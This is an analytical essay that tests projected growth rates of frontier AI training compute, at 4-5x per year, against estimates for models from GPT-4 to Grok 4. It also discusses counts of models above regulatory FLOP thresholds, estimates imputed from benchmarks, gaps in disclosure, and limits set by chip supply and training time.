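Sevilla and colleagues published their growth rates in 2022, about a year before GPT-4, so these can also be tested against it without circularity. Their rate for all models, 4.4x per year, gives 1.9×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, which is almost exactly right. Their data on language models alone showed compute doubling every 4.8 months, or 5.7x per year, which gives about twice GPT-4's compute. Their rate for large-scale models, 2.3x per year, gives only about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 was clearly a large-scale model, so the most accurate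 rate was not the obvious one to choose.

### Five years at 4x or 5x

The recommended range of 4-5x is narrow compared with most of the intervals behind it, yet the difference within it compounds quickly. Over five years,

4^5 = 1,024 and 5^5 = 3,125

so the faster rate produces about three times as much growth. At 4x per year, compute would need about ten months more to grow 3,125-fold. The ends of OpenAI's interval, 2.5x and 10.2x, would give about 100-fold and 110,000-fold growth over the same five years.

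## Since May 2024: models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and whether growth has held

At 4-5x per year, training compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so the largest models soon pass any fixed level, including two with legal importance. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and places extra requirements on their providers (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). In April 2025 the AI Diffusion Framework, a US federal export rule, used 10^26 FLOP to define the models it controlled. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

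### Thirty-three models above 10^25 FLOP

To count the models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven developers with enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also searched benchmark leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It looked more closely at language models whose test scores matched those of the weakest model known to exceed the threshold.

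The search found 33 models by about the middle of 2025, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer count. It labels nine estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure. Epoch AI included OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, because it outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had the hardware for a larger run. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out, so the true number might have been as high as 55.

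The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI did not count different versions of the same underlying model, but it listed OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's later figures for pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training, are almost identical for the three. The three models may therefore share one base model.

### Estimating compute from test scores

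For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and several other models, outsiders know too little about the hardware or the training data to estimate training compute by either of the usual methods. Epoch AI estimated it from their test scores instead, a method known as benchmark imputation. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute was known. It then used the curve to find the compute that matched the score of the model in question. The final estimate was the median across all available tests.

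Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 4.6×10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0×10^24, and 2.6×10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8×10^25.

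An error of 2.2x equals about six months of growth at 4.5x per year, which is tolerable for one model in a long trend. But algorithmic progress can add a bias that grows over time. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, with an interval from 2x to 6x. At that rate, a curve fitted to year-old models would overestimate a new model's training compute about threefold. A growth rate calculated from such estimates would partly measure algorithmic progress.

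Epoch AI therefore did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other imputed models. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1. These use extra compute to work through each problem before answering, so a high score may not indicate a large training run. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so Epoch AI cannot use its fallback method on the models that matter most to the recent trend.

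### Models above 10^26 FLOP

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk.

Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributed the other models below that maximum, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024 with an adjustment for how many models would be near the frontier, and counted those above the threshold.

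The median scenario extended past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6x per year and the number of notable models 18% per year. Two other scenarios varied investment, the number of models and how many of them would be close to the largest.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
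| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The mid-2025 list has only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. A later summary of Epoch AI's findings adds xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26. Three publicly identified models would be far short of even the conservative projection, but this count is a poor test of it because most of the leading models released since then have no public estimate and could be above or below the threshold.

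### Testing the growth rate after 2023

Grok 4 allows a better test of the growth rate than GPT-4 did, because Epoch AI had settled on 4-5x more than a year before its release. The starting point this time is Gemini Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Grok 4 came out about 1.6 years later:

5×10^25 × 4^1.6 ≈ 4.6×10^26 FLOP

5×10^25 × 5^1.6 ≈ 6.6×10^26 FLOP

The estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 lies between the projections for 4x and 5x annual growth, and implies growth of 4.2x per year from Gemini Ultra. Grok-3 fits the trend less well because it used nearly as much compute as Grok 4 but came out five months earlier, when the same calculation gives only 2.6×10^26 to 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Growth from Gemini Ultra to Grok-3 was 6.4x per year. The trend thus held into 2025, though the evidence comes from one company's models and a rough estimate for Gemini Ultra.

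By December 2026, three years after Gemini Ultra, the largest model should have used

5×10^25 × 4^3 = 3.2×10^27 FLOP

or, at 5x per year, 6.3×10^27. That is six to twelve times Grok 4's total. Yet in the second half of 2026, Epoch AI's site still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If it remained the largest in December, compute at the frontier had grown only tenfold in three years, or 2.2x per year. The statement may be out of date, however. The same page named a data centre equivalent to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as the largest in the world, while Epoch AI's November dashboard has one equivalent to 1.5 million.

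The dashboard's growth rate for the largest language models seems unchanged at 5x per year, but it may not reflect growth after 2025. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At 5x per year from January 2020, compute would have grown that much by September 2025 and about 60,000-fold by November 2026. The rounded total therefore suggests that the trend line ends in 2025, even though Epoch AI updated the page a year later. The fit also excludes any model without a compute estimate.

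### Missing figures or slower growth

One explanation for the gap is that developers have trained much larger models without disclosing their compute. Disclosure was already patchy in 2023, when Epoch AI had estimates for 44 of 70 notable base models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, December 2026) notes that most published figures are outsiders' indirect estimates. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the notable models have no estimate at all. The gaps are mainly at the frontier. No developer had directly reported the compute of any leading model in Ritchie's timeline, and almost none of the leading models from the past year had even a rough estimate.

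Slow data entry is unlikely to explain these gaps, since Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release. The companies have the numbers, and Ritchie notes that they need them to report to regulators.

The hardware for an on-trend model also exists. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilisation, the largest known data centre could complete 3.2×10^27 FLOP in about 80 days and 6.3×10^27 in about 160. Its owner, SpaceXAI, would have to devote the whole site to one run, and a model released in 2026 would have needed the chips months earlier. Even so, hardware limits do not rule out undisclosed models of this size.

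The other explanation is that training runs have grown more slowly. Anthropic provided direct evidence for this on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many had used considerably less. The figures include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

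Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, at 1.6×10^25 FLOP. Growth of 4x per year from there would have taken Anthropic's largest model past 10^26 around the middle of 2025, so most of its 2026 models were below that trend. The disclosure also makes Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 look high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed too high as well, at 3×10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, but now thinks several of those models were probably below 10^26.

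However, "most" allows for exceptions, and the frontier trend depends on the largest models. Nesov expects that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that the company's next large run, due to begin in January 2027, will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That would be the largest run on public record, but less than half the compute that growth of 4x per year from Gemini Ultra implies for December 2026.

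Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to algorithms. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. That would explain how spending can rise steeply while individual training runs stay modest. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But because that total may include much more than individual training runs, it can't be used to infer the missing training-compute figures.

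Both explanations can be true. Public estimates have been lacking since mid-2025 because developers have not disclosed enough, but Anthropic's statement makes it unlikely that all the models without estimates kept to the trend of 4-5x growth a year. Growth has probably slowed for a typical leading model, but there is too little public evidence to estimate a growth rate for the largest training run after Grok 4.

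OpenAI's published pretraining losses do not establish how much compute its recent models used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released results for successive OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心, it fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 2020 scaling law applied exactly and compute were the only cause, this drop would require about 30 times as much compute. But better algorithms and data also reduce the loss, and Anthropic's loss fell sharply in 2026 although most of its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of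 accumulated research and then trained several larger models, in which case both better methods and more compute lowered the loss. The loss also omits reinforcement learning, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so it could not be used to work out total compute even if algorithms had not changed.

### Chips, time and the limits to growth

Growth in training compute has three main sources. Epoch AI estimates that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69x per year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 40%, 33% and 27% of the growth. Their product is 3.6x per year, less than the 4.2x growth in training compute, because some models lack data on one or more of the three. Utilisation may have added a little, growing about 1.1x per year, but only 22 models had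 figures for it.

Training time is likely to stop growing first. In a separate analysis of the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had increased 1.4x per year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer can get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, training runs would reach that limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 4-5x per year to about 2.9-3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres.

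The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute did. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In the long run, installed capacity grows at the same rate as the quarterly additions. If the largest run always used the same share of that capacity, and runs kept getting 1.4x longer each year, the largest run's compute would grow 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5x per year. Once runs stopped getting longer, it would grow 2.5x per year. To maintain 5x after that, the largest run would have to double its share of the world's AI chips every year.

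Developers can increase their share of the world's AI computing capacity for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. Any of them could move chips from experiments or customer services to a single training run. But if the largest run used 5% of world capacity and that share doubled each year, it would reach 100% in a little over four years.
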